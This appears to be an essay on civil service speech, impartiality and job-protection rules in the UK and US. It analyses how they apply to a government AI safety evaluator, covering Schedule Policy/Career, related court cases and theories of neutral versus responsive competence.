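Ministers added the media rule in March 2015. Until then, knowledgeable officials could talk to journalists if their managers and a press officer agreed, according to *Civil Servants Speaking Out*. The new rule worried scientists in particular. Three science communication bodies warned in the Science Media Centre's *letter to Francis Maude regarding changes to the Civil Service Code* that thousands of publicly funded researchers were in effect civil servants. About two weeks after the change, the government told the senior officials' union that it had only meant to clarify the existing position.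 It kept the wording but confirmed that the rule covered only contact in an official capacity.

In 2025 the prime minister's communications team issued a stricter instruction, which barred officials from speaking at events with question-and-answer sessions or where journalists were likely to be present. White and Thomas argued in *The government should not ban public servants from speaking in public* that ministers could not attend every specialist event, and that the official who knows the detail is often the best person to explain it. They also argued that a ban would favour outsiders who could get the same information in private. Both work for the Institute for Government, a think tank that holds such events, and they acknowledged this interest. Taken literally, the instruction would have stopped a UK AISI researcher from presenting a paper at a conference and answering questions about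 it.

Ministers defended the guidance as an application of existing rules. In *Civil Servants*, a written answer to Parliament in July 2025, Gould (2025) pointed to the requirement to clear public material in advance. That requirement exists, but requiring clearance for a talk is different from banning it on the grounds that the audience may ask questions.

Markson (2025) reported in *Think tank welcomes 'relaxation' of rules on civil servants speaking in public* that the government had relaxed its position by October. Officials could take part in events for their sector, but might need further approval if the media were likely to attend. Ministers were to be the government's "primary voice", though not necessarily its only one. The head of the civil service had also confirmed that scientific and medical experts could continue their public and media work.

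An AI evaluator has a good claim to be a scientific expert, but outsiders cannot check whether the guidance treats her as one because it is unpublished. In November 2025 the minister responsible told Parliament that he had no plans to publish it (Thomas-Symonds, 2025, in *Institute For Government*).

### What government scientists may publish

Government scientists can still publish research, and UK AISI regularly does. A researcher there must clear a paper that draws on her official work, but she does not need special approval to publish it in a learned journal or conference proceedings. She would need that approval to publish her official work as a book with a commercial publisher.

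The Management Code also bars officials from taking part in their official capacity, even anonymously, in surveys of opinions on policy. This rule matters because researchers in this field often survey one another. The evaluator could not, as a UK AISI scientist, fill in a questionnaire about whether governments should license AI developers. Filling in one about when AI will pass a particular technical test would be easier to defend, because that is not a policy question.

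Some government scientists have more freedom by convention. *Political Impartiality* describes the Chief Medical Officer's post as largely independent of ministers, and notes that Sir Chris Whitty could show his discomfort with some policies during the Covid pandemic. One of his predecessors, Sir Liam Donaldson, told a Commons committee in 2005 that he had considered resigning because the government would not ban smoking in all public places. The ban came into force in 2007. But in 2009 Professor Adrian Smith, a senior official for science and research, wrote personal apologies to two cabinet ministers after he called the government's new school diplomas "schizophrenic" and opposition politicians seized on the remark.

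Donaldson had a recognised public role and was answering to Parliament on a question of health, whereas Smith was criticising a colleague's policy. An ordinary model evaluator has no public role, so her position is closer to Smith's. Ministers can also end an outside adviser's appointment over public comments, as they did in 2009 with David Nutt, the chair of the government's drugs advisory council.

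The rules tighten before elections. During the 2024 general election campaign, officials had to turn down events where someone might ask them about future policy or a public controversy. Government statisticians and social researchers had to limit their commentary to basic factual clarification, and to postpone or abandon one-off research that might cause controversy or bear on an election issue. The guidance extended these principles to "other government analytical services", which could include AI testing. If UK AISI had finished a worrying report on a new model that June, it might well have held it back until after the vote. But essential business continued and ministers remained in charge, so staff could still have warned them privately.

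Independent academics are free to speak throughout an election campaign. Heywood (2017), in *Cabinet Secretary letter to Science Media Centre*, distinguished them from the staff of public bodies, who should not comment on politically controversial matters during that time. Fox (2024), in *pre election period*, recalled that researchers at universities and research institutes had heard that they must stay silent, which a senior Cabinet Office official called overreach. The 2026 guidance protects commentary even from academics who hold public appointments or non-executive roles in government. A professor who sits on an advisory board could therefore discuss AI risk on television a week before polling day, but could not count on this protection while on secondment to UK AISI.

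### The post and the donation

If the evaluator is at Grade 7 or above, her department could treat the post as banned political activity. If she is more junior, she would need permission and probably would not get it. At either level, she would be commenting on a controversy that affects her own minister. Leaving out her job title would do much to protect an American official, but it helps her less because her duty of reticence also applies outside work.

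She has some safer options. With clearance, she could share and explain published UK AISI results. *Political Impartiality* also advises that middle-ranking and junior officials can write to their MPs and make political points like anyone else, as long as they do not mention their jobs. Ministers can permit much more than an official could do on her own, as the prime minister's office did when it published the letter from two of UK AISI's leaders.

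The donation raises fewer problems. Britain limits election spending and has no close equivalent of the American super PAC, so she would probably give to a party, a candidate or a campaign group. The Management Code does not list giving money as a national political activity, even for the restricted group, but a general rule forbids any political activity that "might be seen to compromise" an official's impartial service. A private gift of £50 is unlikely to be seen that way, but one large enough to put her name on the public register of party donors might be, especially if the party was best known for its AI policy.

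Asking others for money is riskier because a fundraiser makes her allegiance known to everyone she approaches, although Britain has no equivalent of the Hatch Act's specific ban on fundraising. If she also became the group's treasurer or secretary, she might be holding party office. *Political Impartiality* gives the example of Dominic Shaw, an economist whom the Department for Education dismissed in 2023. He was reportedly secretary of the London branch of the Young Fabians, a group with ties to Labour, and vice-president of a pro-European campaign group.

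### Whether the law would protect her belief

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects a British official's freedom of expression, but it allows restrictions that are necessary in a democratic society. In *Ahmed v United Kingdom* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights upheld limits on the political activities of senior local government officers by six votes to three. The limits on speech in that case concerned attempts to influence support for a party, so the ruling would be less help to a department that had punished an AI evaluator for a post that mentioned no party.

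She might also argue that her employer had discriminated against her because of a philosophical belief, which the Equality Act 2010 forbids. The leading case is about climate change. Tim Nicholson was head of sustainability at Grainger, a property company that made him redundant in 2008. He believed that humanity was heading for catastrophic climate change and that everyone had a moral duty to help prevent it. In *Grainger v Nicholson* (2009), the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that the law could protect such a belief if it met five criteria:

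1. The person must genuinely hold the belief.
2. It must be a belief, and not an opinion or viewpoint based on the present state of information available.
3. It must concern a weighty and substantial aspect of human life and behaviour.
4. It must attain a certain level of cogency, seriousness, cohesion and importance.
5. It must be worthy of respect in a democratic society, compatible with human dignity and not in conflict with the fundamental rights of others.

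None of the leading appeal cases concerns AI, so a tribunal would have to reason by analogy. The evaluator could easily show that she was sincere and that human extinction is a weighty subject. Her belief would probably be cogent enough, since many serious researchers share it and a tribunal does not have to agree with it.

She would probably also meet the requirement that the belief be worthy of respect. In *Forstater v CGD Europe* (2021), the appeal tribunal said that only extreme beliefs, comparable to Nazism or totalitarianism, fail it. A belief that people should use violence to stop AI companies might fail, but a belief that governments should slow AI development would not. Some claims have failed on this requirement. In 2019 a tribunal upheld the dismissal of Paula Walters, a UKIP politician and civil servant who had tweeted that she could not tell a migrant from a terrorist. It found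 that her belief that she could say anything about anyone was not worthy of respect.

She would have the most trouble showing that her view is a belief rather than an opinion. In *McClintock v Department of Constitutional Affairs* (2007), McClintock, a magistrate, did not want to place children with same-sex couples because he thought there was too little evidence about how the children would fare. The appeal tribunal held that this was an opinion based on information, or the lack of it, so the law did not protect it. Suppose the evaluator puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20 per cent and says she would halve that figure if the next three models passed her tests. She is reasoning as a scientist should, but this makes her view sound like McClintock's opinion.

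Nicholson succeeded on this point, even though his belief also drew on science, because it included a moral duty that shaped how he travelled, what he bought and how he renovated his home. A forecast alone would probably fail, but the evaluator would have a better case if she could show something similar, for example that she had turned down a job at an AI company because she thought it wrong to speed up the technology.

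If her belief did qualify, her department could not dismiss her simply for holding it, but it might be able to discipline her for her post. In *Higgs v Farmor's School* (2025), the Court of Appeal held that an employer may act against an objectionable way of expressing a protected belief, but only if its response is proportionate. The department would argue that it restricts every official's comments on controversial policies, whatever they believe. That is a strong argument for telling her to delete the post, but a weaker one for dismissing her over a first offence. The argument would be weaker still if the department had let a colleague post that fears about AI are nonsense, since the Equality Act also protects a lack of belief.

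## The case for officials who serve every government alike

Many rules on what officials may say and do rest on an ideal that political scientists call neutral competence. Under this ideal, expert officials give leaders frank advice and then carry out lawful decisions, whoever governs. An evaluator who followed it would write the memo arguing against her leaders' policy, but she would not leak the withheld result or stall an instruction. She would probably also keep her views on slowing AI to herself, even in the United States, where the law lets her post them.

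### Weber on obedience

The German sociologist Max Weber gave the best-known defence of the obedient official in his 1919 lecture *Politics as Vocation*. Weber thought an official's honour lay in carrying out a superior's order conscientiously, "exactly as if the order agreed with his own conviction". The official may object first, but if the superior insists, he must carry out the order even if he still thinks it is wrong. Weber believed the whole machinery of the state would fall to pieces without this self-denial.

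Weber held politicians to the opposite standard from officials. A politician takes sides, fights, and bears a personal responsibility that he cannot pass to anyone else. An official who fights for a cause from inside the government has some of a politician's influence without having to answer for it. Weber complained that Germany had repeatedly put officials of high moral standing into leading positions, where they proved to be irresponsible politicians. An AI evaluator's sincerity would therefore not have reassured him.

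### Is neutral competence democratic?

Kaufman (1956), in *Emerging Conflicts in the Doctrines of Public Administration*, argued that Americans had organised their government in pursuit of three values, one after another. The first was representativeness, which meant giving power to legislatures and elected officers. The second was neutral competence, which meant expert work done by objective standards and not out of loyalty to a person or party. The third was executive leadership, which put a president or governor firmly in charge of the administration.

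Supporters of neutral competence usually argued that it helped representative government work. Elected leaders cannot steer a chaotic administration, so they gain power when competent people run it. But Kaufman noted that some reformers had lost faith in the people's capacity to rule themselves and wanted an aristocracy of talent. Many leaders of the American civil service movement came from patrician families. A critic today might likewise suspect that a small group of highly paid AI specialists wants an aristocracy of talent.

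Nechemias's *Gaus Lecturer Kaufman Predicts Struggle within Public Administration* summarises a 1986 lecture in which Kaufman returned to the subject. Supporters of a neutral civil service had allied with supporters of a strong presidency during the New Deal. By 1956, officials' opposition to President Eisenhower's programmes had shown that the two aims could conflict.

### Friedrich against Finer

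In 1940 and 1941 two political scientists argued about what makes an official responsible. Carl Friedrich, a Harvard professor, thought that officials were already making policy and that legislators could not control them by orders alone. He wanted officials to feel responsible to the technical standards of their profession and to public sentiment. For example, a government scientist's peers can spot shoddy work that a legislator would miss.

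Herman Finer, a British political scientist, replied that an inner sense of duty could not replace having to answer to somebody. If an official is the only judge of his own conduct, nobody can correct him when he is wrong. Finer wanted elected representatives to direct officials in as much detail as was technically feasible. He thought officials should pursue what the public says it wants rather than what they believe it needs. He also argued that this control made government more efficient in the long run.

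Friedrich opened his article with the Munich Pact of 1938, in which Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia. Finer presumed Friedrich meant to show that officials' responsibility to Parliament was ineffective. It's a fair challenge, since an elected government can make a terrible mistake while its officials do exactly what it asks.

Suppose the evaluator's leaders tell her to stop testing whether models can escape human control. Friedrich would have her ask what other experts think of the decision, while Finer would have her ask who is entitled to make it and then make sure those people know what they are giving up. Friedrich's approach works badly here because experts disagree so widely about catastrophic AI risk that the answer would depend on which colleagues she asked. But under Finer's approach, a minister who can't read the test results depends on the evaluator to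 report them honestly, and only her professional conscience guarantees that she will. Finer's system of control therefore needs some of Friedrich's inner responsibility to work.

### Heclo and the president's budget office

The political scientist Hugh Heclo gave neutral competence its best-known modern definition in 1975. He said officials should give partisan bosses their cooperation and best independent judgment, and be "sufficiently uncommitted to be able to do so for a succession of partisan leaders". Stuart Shapiro, a public policy scholar, quotes this definition in an article for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

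Heclo was writing about the Office of Management and Budget, which helps the president draw up the federal budget. President Franklin Roosevelt had staffed its predecessor mainly with career officials. According to the Miller Center's *'The instruments with which to work'*, this was meant to support the office of the presidency as well as the person who held it.

Pfiffner's *OMB* describes how career budget staff used to follow candidates' campaign promises, work out what they would cost, and give the analysis to whoever won. President Truman reportedly told the staff, "Give me your best professional analysis, I'll make the political judgement." According to an old office joke, the budget staff would stay to prepare an orderly transition if Martians invaded and everyone else left Washington.

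Heclo complained that the office had moved from advising presidents in private to promoting their policies to outsiders. This shift went further in the 1980s, when career staff prepared more than fifty documents attacking wasteful spending by Congress. Pfiffner reports that the office lost credibility with Congress, partly because of this advocacy and partly because its economic forecasts were consistently too optimistic. The nonpartisan Congressional Budget Office, founded in 1974, produced more accurate forecasts.

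Presidents Kennedy and Johnson found the older, more detached office too slow to come up with new programmes. Even its career staff, when they assessed their own work in 1959, strongly supported bringing in more political appointees. Officials' detachment may frustrate the president they serve, even though it makes them useful to the next one.

### The British advice to find another job

British officials often put the case more bluntly. *Political Impartiality* quotes Jill Rutter, an experienced former official, who says people shouldn't join the civil service if they can't work on a policy they disagree with, since "lots of other careers are available". The guide also describes an information officer with extreme right-wing and anti-union views who "worked flat out" for Tony Benn, a minister on the left of the Labour Party.

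Rutter accepts that officials can have opinions. Lord O'Donnell, a former head of the civil service, said that an official's job is "to be impartial, but not neutral". He compared officials to a rugby referee, who favours neither team but is firm about the rules. Officials should be willing to recommend one policy over another, as long as they would give the same advice to a minister from another party.

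Rutter's advice is easier for a generalist to follow than for a specialist. An official who dislikes a transport policy can ask to move to health. Someone who has spent ten years learning to test AI models has fewer places to go within government, and if she leaves, her team may struggle to replace her. It is still reasonable to expect her to decide, before she joins, whether she could keep working after ministers reject her advice.

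### The argument in premises

These writers' reasons fit together into one argument:

1. Voters did not choose career officials and cannot vote them out.
2. Officials know much more about their subject than the leaders they serve, so they can steer a decision without anyone noticing.
3. Leaders who think the experts belong to the other side will ignore them, and will remove them if they can.
4. Expertise takes years to build, and a purge can destroy it in weeks.
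5. Officials should therefore advise frankly, carry out lawful decisions, and avoid commitments that would make them useless to the next government.

Weber said that in routine matters the head of a division in a German ministry was more powerful than the minister, because the division head understood the technical problems far better. Expertise may give an AI evaluator even more power. If she tells a minister that a model failed a safety test, he probably can't tell whether the test was sensible.

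Some evidence suggests that officials don't usually abuse this power. A study of senior federal executives published by Brookings concluded that these executives will carry out elected leaders' wishes if those leaders agree on what they want and provide realistic policies and adequate support. American leaders often don't agree. When members of Congress asked why the US centre had stopped publishing its test reports, its staff were answering to two sets of elected leaders who wanted different things. A British evaluator is in a simpler position because her duty is to ministers.

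An official's lack of a mandate and her hidden power are reasons for her to obey, but they would also support demanding her active loyalty to the leader's programme. The case for neutral competence is distinctive because it also considers the next government. Neutral competence requires some job security, since few people will give unwelcome advice if they can lose their jobs for it. According to *Protection versus Flexibility*, traditionalists made this point when Congress reformed the American civil service in 1978.

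Neutrality makes a purge harder to justify but can't prevent one. Shapiro interviewed 50 officials, mostly at agencies that pride themselves on standing apart from politics. One of these agencies was the Economic Research Service, part of the Agriculture Department, whose economists set out the options and never recommended one. The first Trump administration still moved the service's headquarters to Kansas City, which Shapiro interprets as an attempt to overhaul its staff. Neutral experts can lose their jobs if leaders don't want to hear what they find.

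### What trust would buy an AI evaluator

Suppose that in October 2028 the US centre finds that a new model can guide a novice through making a toxin. In January a new president takes office, with a team that wants to build AI faster. The new team has some reason to believe the official who ran the test if she has a record of serving administrations of both parties and reporting reassuring results as readily as alarming ones. But if the first thing they find is her post calling for a slowdown, they have an easy excuse to ignore the result, even if the test was perfect.

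It would also help if she stayed on because she would know how earlier models did on the same test and which results were false alarms. The companies that share their models voluntarily would be dealing with someone they knew.

Impartiality should appeal to an official who is frightened of AI. Her warning is most useful if it persuades leaders who didn't want to hear it, and they are more likely to listen if she has not campaigned against them. The case gets mild support from UK AISI, which has kept testing models since Labour replaced the Conservatives in 2024. But both governments wanted the testing, so its survival is weak evidence of what would happen under a government that didn't.

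The benefits of impartiality also take time to arrive. An official who expects a catastrophe within two years gains little from the trust of a government that takes office in three, so she might argue that she should use her credibility now. Much of the disagreement over how such officials should behave depends on how soon they expect the danger and how sure they can be of that.

### Choices that orders leave open

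Critics of neutral competence point out that no order settles every question. The US centre's instruction to focus on "demonstrable risks" leaves the evaluator to decide how many attempts a model should get at a dangerous task and how much help to a novice is too much. Her choices affect whether the model looks safe.

Defenders of impartiality can accept that officials use judgment. Shapiro notes in *Threats to Administrative Competence* that some scholars read Woodrow Wilson, who helped found the study of administration in 1887, as wanting to keep only partisanship out of administration, not all policymaking. An official can use judgment without using it for a party. She can also make her choices visible by reporting how the result would change under a stricter threshold and asking her leaders which risk they will accept.

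Leaving value judgments to ministers works better for large choices than for small ones. An official evaluating an AI model makes hundreds of minor decisions in a single test, and no minister will review them all. She can keep her own values out of those decisions only if facts and values can be separated in this field.

### Loyal service to a reckless policy

In *Bureaucracy and Constitutionalism*, the American political scientist Norton Long objected on moral grounds to the conventional view of the official. He complained that it made the official like Aristotle's slave, who could receive the commands of reason but could not reason for himself. Long called this role "neutral docility". An official who obeyed every order could help a government do something monstrous.

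Neutral competence requires officials to carry out only lawful orders, and it leaves them free to object or resign. Paul du Gay, in *The Bureaucratic Vocation*, defends the official's role as valuable in itself, because civil peace and individual liberty depend on a working state. An official who carries out a policy she dislikes may be acting on a moral conviction about democracy.

Other officials could also use the freedom she claims. If she may stall an order because she thinks AI will kill people, a colleague may hide her test results because he thinks delaying AI will cause deaths by holding up new medicines. Both are sincere, and voters chose neither. Anyone who defends guerrilla government, in which officials covertly resist their leaders, needs a rule that would also stop the colleague.

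This is a good reply for most policies, because voters can throw out a government that gets them wrong and the next one can repair much of the damage. It is weaker for an irreversible catastrophe, because if AI killed everyone, there would be no next election. Even then, fear alone would not justify the evaluator in taking the decision away from elected leaders. She would need strong evidence that the danger was real and that disobeying would reduce it.

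### Would neutral people learn the subject?

Learning to test advanced AI takes years, and an official who is paid much the same whether or not she becomes an expert has little financial reason to do it. She may do it anyway if she cares about the result and expects to influence it. A government that wants expertise may therefore have to hire people with strong views, give them secure jobs and let them have some say over policy. If it hires only people who don't care about the result, it may end up with little expertise.

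This is a serious objection, but caring about a subject is different from insisting on one policy. An evaluator can care a great deal about whether a model would help a terrorist and still accept that ministers decide what to do about it. People also learn for other reasons, such as to earn the respect of their profession. That probably mattered to the economists Shapiro interviewed at the Economic Research Service and the Congressional Budget Office, who felt as much kinship with academic economists as with other government employees.

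AI testers have a further reason to learn, even if they have no influence over government policy, because companies will pay for their skills. But they can also easily leave for those companies when ministers ignore them, so a government that wants to keep neutral experts has to show them that it reads their advice, even when it decides against it.

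## The case for making policy officials answer to elected leaders

Some political scientists, and the current US government, think officials who influence policy should do more than stay neutral. They want these officials to use their skills to advance the elected leader's programme, and they want leaders to be able to remove anyone who won't. Political scientists call this ideal responsiveness. An AI evaluator who accepted it could still write a memo against a policy she thought dangerous. But if her leaders then decided to speed up testing, she would look for ways to make faster testing succeed, whereas a neutral official might only do as she was told.

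### Moe and responsive competence

The political scientist Terry Moe gave this ideal its best-known name, "responsive competence", in his 1985 essay *The Politicized Presidency*. Moe argued that voters hold a president responsible for almost everything the government does, although the president shares control of it with Congress, the courts and agencies that have their own habits. Such a president has limited use for neutral competence and wants ability that he can direct to his own ends. He gets it by placing loyal people throughout the agencies and moving decisions into the White House.

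Moe was mainly explaining why presidents behave this way. He thought the pressure came from the office rather than the character of whoever held it, so presidents of both parties would feel it. Whether officials ought to be responsive is a separate question, but Moe's account suggests one reason they should be. It seems unfair to blame a president for the work of people he cannot direct.

Responsive competence still requires officials to be good at their jobs. A president who wants to build AI quickly gains nothing from a loyal tester who fails to notice that a model can help someone make a toxin, because voters would blame the president for any resulting attack.

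### The argument of the 2026 rule

The US government made its fullest case for responsiveness in the rule of 6 February 2026 that created Schedule Policy/Career. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) argues that because Article II of the Constitution vests executive power in the president, officials who use that power do so on his behalf. OPM concludes that they have authority over policy only if they use it faithfully, in line with the Constitution, the law and the president's agenda.

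Some critics of the draft rule said an independent bureaucracy protects against authoritarian government. The office replied that officials who quietly block a president's policies erode democracy, because voters cannot remove them.

The office also has a theory about why officials would do this. Career staff largely decide which of their colleagues get promoted, and they work together for much longer than any president serves. They may therefore do better by advancing their agency's interests than the president's. The office says they put "loyalty to their building" first. The economist William Niskanen argued in 1971 that officials typically try to enlarge their own bureau's budget whether or not the public benefits.

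This part of the argument applies less well to the US centre than to an old department. The centre is only a few years old, so its staff have had little time to develop loyalty to the institution. They might be more loyal to a cause or a profession, and the office's reasoning would apply to that loyalty too.

### The evidence of resistance

The office cites dozens of examples of career staff resisting presidents, and some are fairly convincing. For example, the Education Department told the office that during Trump's first term its career employees would not constructively help draft important regulations, including rules on sex discrimination in education, so political appointees had to write most of them. Trump's appointees ran the department when it made this statement, so it had an interest in the matter, but it was also in a position to know.

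Another example is the Environmental Protection Agency under President Reagan. The political scientist B. Dan Wood found in 1988 that the agency's staff had moved enforcement of clean air law in the opposite direction from what the administration wanted. Critics of the rule pointed out that the agency had no Senate-confirmed head at the time. The office answered that the agency had an acting head, and that the staff's enthusiasm for regulating seemed to matter even after the Senate confirmed a permanent one.

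Other examples are weaker. Early in 2025, an administrative judge at the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission emailed all its staff to say that she would not help carry out "illegal executive orders". The office confirmed that the email was real. But the email itself told her managers about her refusal, so they did not need new powers to discover it. An undercover journalist also filmed a White House employee talking about how career staff "slow-walk" initiatives they dislike. Critics objected that the office had misdescribed what the man said he would do himself, and the office replied that it had plenty of other examples.

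The item on the office's list most relevant to an AI evaluator is a 2017 Bloomberg article. Among its examples of resistance are employees of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration who kept issuing reports at odds with the Trump administration's policies. That agency is part of the Commerce Department, as is the US centre. A critic argued that the officials in the article were following legal requirements, filling in for absent appointees or giving candid advice, but the office disagreed. If publishing an inconvenient scientific report counts as resistance, an evaluator who does her job well could also be counted as resisting.

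The examples show that some officials resist, but not how many. The office accepts that most federal employees do their jobs faithfully, and says that "a significant minority" do not. It has no survey or count showing whether this minority is 2 per cent or 20 per cent of policy staff.

### Why at-will employment is the remedy

An employer can dismiss an at-will employee for any lawful reason, without the usual procedures. The office thinks officials with influence over policy should be at-will employees because those procedures are too slow and uncertain. In surveys by the Merit Systems Protection Board, only 41 per cent of federal supervisors were confident that they could remove someone for serious misconduct, and 26 per cent for poor performance. The health department, which has about 90,000 employees, dismissed between four and seven tenured staff a year for poor performance from 2022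 to 2024. A workforce of that size very likely had more poor performers than that.

These figures are good evidence that dismissal is difficult, but they mostly concern poor performance. One critic objected that the office had not cited a single case in which leaders confronted an official who was resisting policy, tried the existing procedures and failed. The office answered that resistance is widespread and that this proves the existing tools are insufficient. But resistance could also be widespread because leaders have not used those tools.

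The office says it would have accepted the president's judgment that resistance is a serious problem even if the evidence had not convinced it. Its case therefore depends in the end on its reading of Article II rather than on the evidence, and someone who doubts that reading has much less reason to accept the rule.

### How Schedule Policy/Career works

The legal basis for Schedule Policy/Career is an exception in the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978. The Act limits when agencies can dismiss employees but exempts jobs of a "confidential, policy-determining, policy-making, or policy-advocating character". For four decades presidents used this exception only for political appointees. In October 2020 President Trump created Schedule F, which applied it to career officials. No agency had moved anyone into the schedule when President Biden abolished it three months later. Biden's administration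 issued a rule in 2024 to make the schedule harder to bring back, but Trump revived it under its present name on his first day back in office.

Agencies propose posts for the schedule, the Office of Personnel Management reviews the proposals, and the president decides. Likely candidates include officials who draft regulations, people who work in policy offices, and the supervisors of both. The Senior Executive Service is outside the schedule because it has its own rules. An official already in a post moves with it and cannot appeal the move to the Merit Systems Protection Board.

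The table compares her position before and after, assuming that she has completed her trial period.

| | Ordinary career post | Schedule Policy/Career post |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Normally by open competition on merit | By the same method as before |
| Personal support for the president | Not required | Not required |
| Notice of dismissal and a chance to reply | Legal right | No legal right |
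| Appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board | Yes | No |
| Enforcement of the ban on retaliation | Office of Special Counsel | The employing agency |
| Bonus for joining the government | Possible | Not for new recruits |

The rule keeps several nonpartisan features. Agencies may not impose loyalty tests. Officials need not agree with the president's policies, but they must carry them out faithfully and as well as they can, within the limits of their oath to the Constitution. Agencies can dismiss officials who don't. When OPM announced the rule, it added that agencies may not use the schedule for mass layoffs or to bypass the normal procedures for cutting staff.

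The change in protection against retaliation may matter more than the loss of appeals. Federal law bars agencies from punishing employees for reporting wrongdoing or for their political affiliation, and the Office of Special Counsel, which is outside the employee's agency, investigates complaints. Officials in the new schedule lose these statutory protections. Their agencies must instead write and enforce internal policies that forbid the same acts. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, said the rule preserves whistleblower protections. It does preserve the prohibition, but an evaluator who believed her department had demoted her for reporting a suppressed test result would have to ask that department to enforce its policy against its own managers.

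The office expects the schedule to cover about 50,000 posts, or 2 per cent of the federal workforce, but Trump has started with far fewer. Wagner (2026) reported in *Trump’s edict making 8,000 feds at-will employees draws swift outcry* that a June 2026 order applied to about 8,000 employees and that agencies had a week to reclassify them.

### Could the government move an AI evaluator?

It is not clear whether the June order included posts at NIST or at the US centre within it. The answer isn't in the rule, which sets out a category and leaves the president to choose the jobs.

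It would be odd to class an evaluator who only runs experiments as a policy official, because she measures what a model can do and someone else decides what to do about it. A colleague who drafts the centre's guidance on how companies should test their models is easier to describe as making policy, even though the guidance is voluntary. It would be easier still to describe the head of a testing team who also briefs the White House that way.

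These distinctions give the evaluator less protection than they seem to. If an official objected that she did no policy work, the office notes, the administration could add some to her duties. A court might not help her either, because two federal appeals courts ruled in the 2000s that judges could not review the attorney general's decision to classify a trustee's job as a policy post.

She might have a better legal argument if the president moved only a few people. The office says that an order covering thousands of varied jobs works like a general law, so the Constitution doesn't entitle each employee to a hearing first. But it accepts that individual hearings may be necessary when a government strips protection from a few employees in similar jobs. An order covering only the US centre's evaluators would look much more like that second case.

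### What the critics say

The office received 40,500 comments on its draft. About 94 per cent opposed it, 5 per cent supported it and the rest were neutral or mixed. This count is weak evidence of whether the rule is right, because people who write to the government about personnel rules are not a random sample of the public, and many of these were current or former officials with their own jobs in mind.

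The main legal objection is that Congress meant the phrase about policy jobs to cover only political appointees. The office replies that Congress used some of the same words in the same Act to define the Senior Executive Service, where at least 90 per cent of posts must go to career officials. Critics also say it would be absurd for Congress to let a president dismiss middle-ranking policy staff at will while protecting the executives above them. The office answers that agency heads already have more control over senior executives, whom they can reassign at will and demote for poor performance without an outside appeal. These replies are reasonable, but presidents of both parties read the law more narrowly for forty years, which counts against the office's interpretation.

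Other critics fear a return of patronage. A ban on loyalty tests is only useful if someone can enforce it, and an official who suspects her agency dismissed her for her politics can no longer appeal to the board. The office says the president has no interest in losing experienced staff who don't obstruct him. That is probably true of most staff, but it's less reassuring to an evaluator who has posted that governments should slow AI down, because her leaders may take the post as a sign that she will obstruct them later.

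Commenters also warned that political appointees could use the threat of dismissal to make officials alter or withhold scientific data. The office replied that most American workers are employed at will and still do good work. It added that nobody had given examples of such abuses in state governments that employ scientists at will.

### The court cases

Two separate disputes are in the courts. One concerns Schedule Policy/Career, where the government argues that Congress allowed it to remove certain officials' protections. The National Treasury Employees Union sued over the schedule in January 2025. The other concerns people whom the government dismissed while they still had those protections. In that dispute, the government argues that Article II lets the president override the protections.

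The leading "Article II" case so far is about Maurene Comey, a federal prosecutor in New York for nearly ten years and the daughter of James Comey, the former FBI director and opponent of Trump. In July 2025 Justice Department officials dismissed her by email, citing Article II of the Constitution. District judge Furman (2026) ruled on 26 October, in *Comey v. United States Department of Justice*, that the dismissal broke the Civil Service Reform Act. The government had argued that Congress could not limit the removal of prosecutors at all. Furman replied that the Supreme Court had for nearly two centuries let Congress restrict the removal of "inferior officers", the constitutional term for officials below the top rank. He awarded Comey back pay until December 2025, when, he inferred, she had taken another job.

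The Justice Department plans to appeal, according to *DOJ defends Maurene Comey's firing; Judge Furman rules it unlawful* (The Dispute Index, 2026). In June, the full Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which normally decides cases in panels of three judges, agreed to hear a challenge to such firings (Wagner, 2026, *In rare move, full appeals court agrees to hear case*). Because this court hears appeals from the Merit Systems Protection Board, its ruling could affect far more federal employees than Judge Furman's. In December, *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration’s Article II firing of immigration judge* (Wagner, 2026) described another suit that a judge had allowed to proceed.

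Chuzi (2026) argues in *Article II firings don't erase federal employees' civil service protections* that Furman's decision and another, in *Comans*, matter to career workers who received similar letters. Chuzi represents fired employees, so this is an advocate's view, but it follows from Furman's reasoning. An AI evaluator in an ordinary career post who received such a letter could make much the same argument as Comey.

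An official moved to Schedule Policy/Career could not simply rely on Comey's win. Comey won because a statute protected her, and the schedule is meant to take officials outside that statute. If the government loses the "Article II" cases, the schedule will become more important as its main lawful way to dismiss career policy staff quickly. If it wins them broadly, it may hardly need the schedule.

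### Would she still give bad news?

Suppose an evaluator in the new schedule finds that a model gives a novice useful help with a pathogen, two weeks before her leaders announce a partnership with the company that made it. The rule does not forbid her to tell them, and the office says employees may still discuss concerns about a policy with their managers. But her leaders could dismiss her the next day and cite poor performance, and she could not make them defend that reason before the board.

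The risk of dismissal could affect an official who tests AI models even if she never sees anyone lose a job. She might write that the model gave "some help" instead of "useful help", or run one more round of tests and report after the launch. Her leaders would find this hard to detect, because a softened warning looks just like a mild result. A president who wanted responsive competence would then get less competent work.

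The office's best reply is that a president gains nothing by removing employees who give "reasoned, candid advice." That is true of a president who thinks about his whole term, but the person who decides whether to dismiss an evaluator may be an appointee several levels down who is worried about next week's announcement.

At-will employment could also make leaders more willing to listen to officials, because leaders who can remove an obstructive official have less reason to exclude them all. If the Education Department's account is right, its appointees drafted rules without much help from the people who knew the subject best. Evaluators may do more good without job security if giving it up means that leaders consult them.

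AI testers may also be braver than other officials, since companies want to hire them. An evaluator who could double her salary by leaving has less to fear from dismissal than a specialist in farm subsidies. But if she took the job because she thinks AI could kill everyone, she may care far more about staying in government than about her salary, which would let her leaders pressure her by threatening to dismiss her.

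There is little direct evidence on whether losing job protections makes officials less candid. The office cites a Congressional Budget Office estimate that three-quarters of federal employees value their protections against dismissal at less than 5 per cent of their salary. This suggests that the schedule won't hurt recruitment much in general, but an employee can place little value on job security and still keep quiet once she loses it. The lack of known abuses among state scientists is also weak evidence, because a scientist who slants a result to keep her job has good reason to hide it.

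Comey's case shows that the old protections were limited. They didn't stop the government from dismissing her, and she waited fifteen months for a judge to rule that it had acted unlawfully. The prospect of back pay after fifteen months might not do much to encourage an evaluator to report a dangerous result, though it is more than the new schedule offers.

The June 2026 order gives researchers a chance to gather better evidence. They could compare the 8,000 officials with colleagues in similar jobs who kept their protections, and ask both groups how often they have told a superior something unwelcome. For AI testing, they could also check whether the reports that reach political leaders match the raw results.

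## The case for officials committed to a mission

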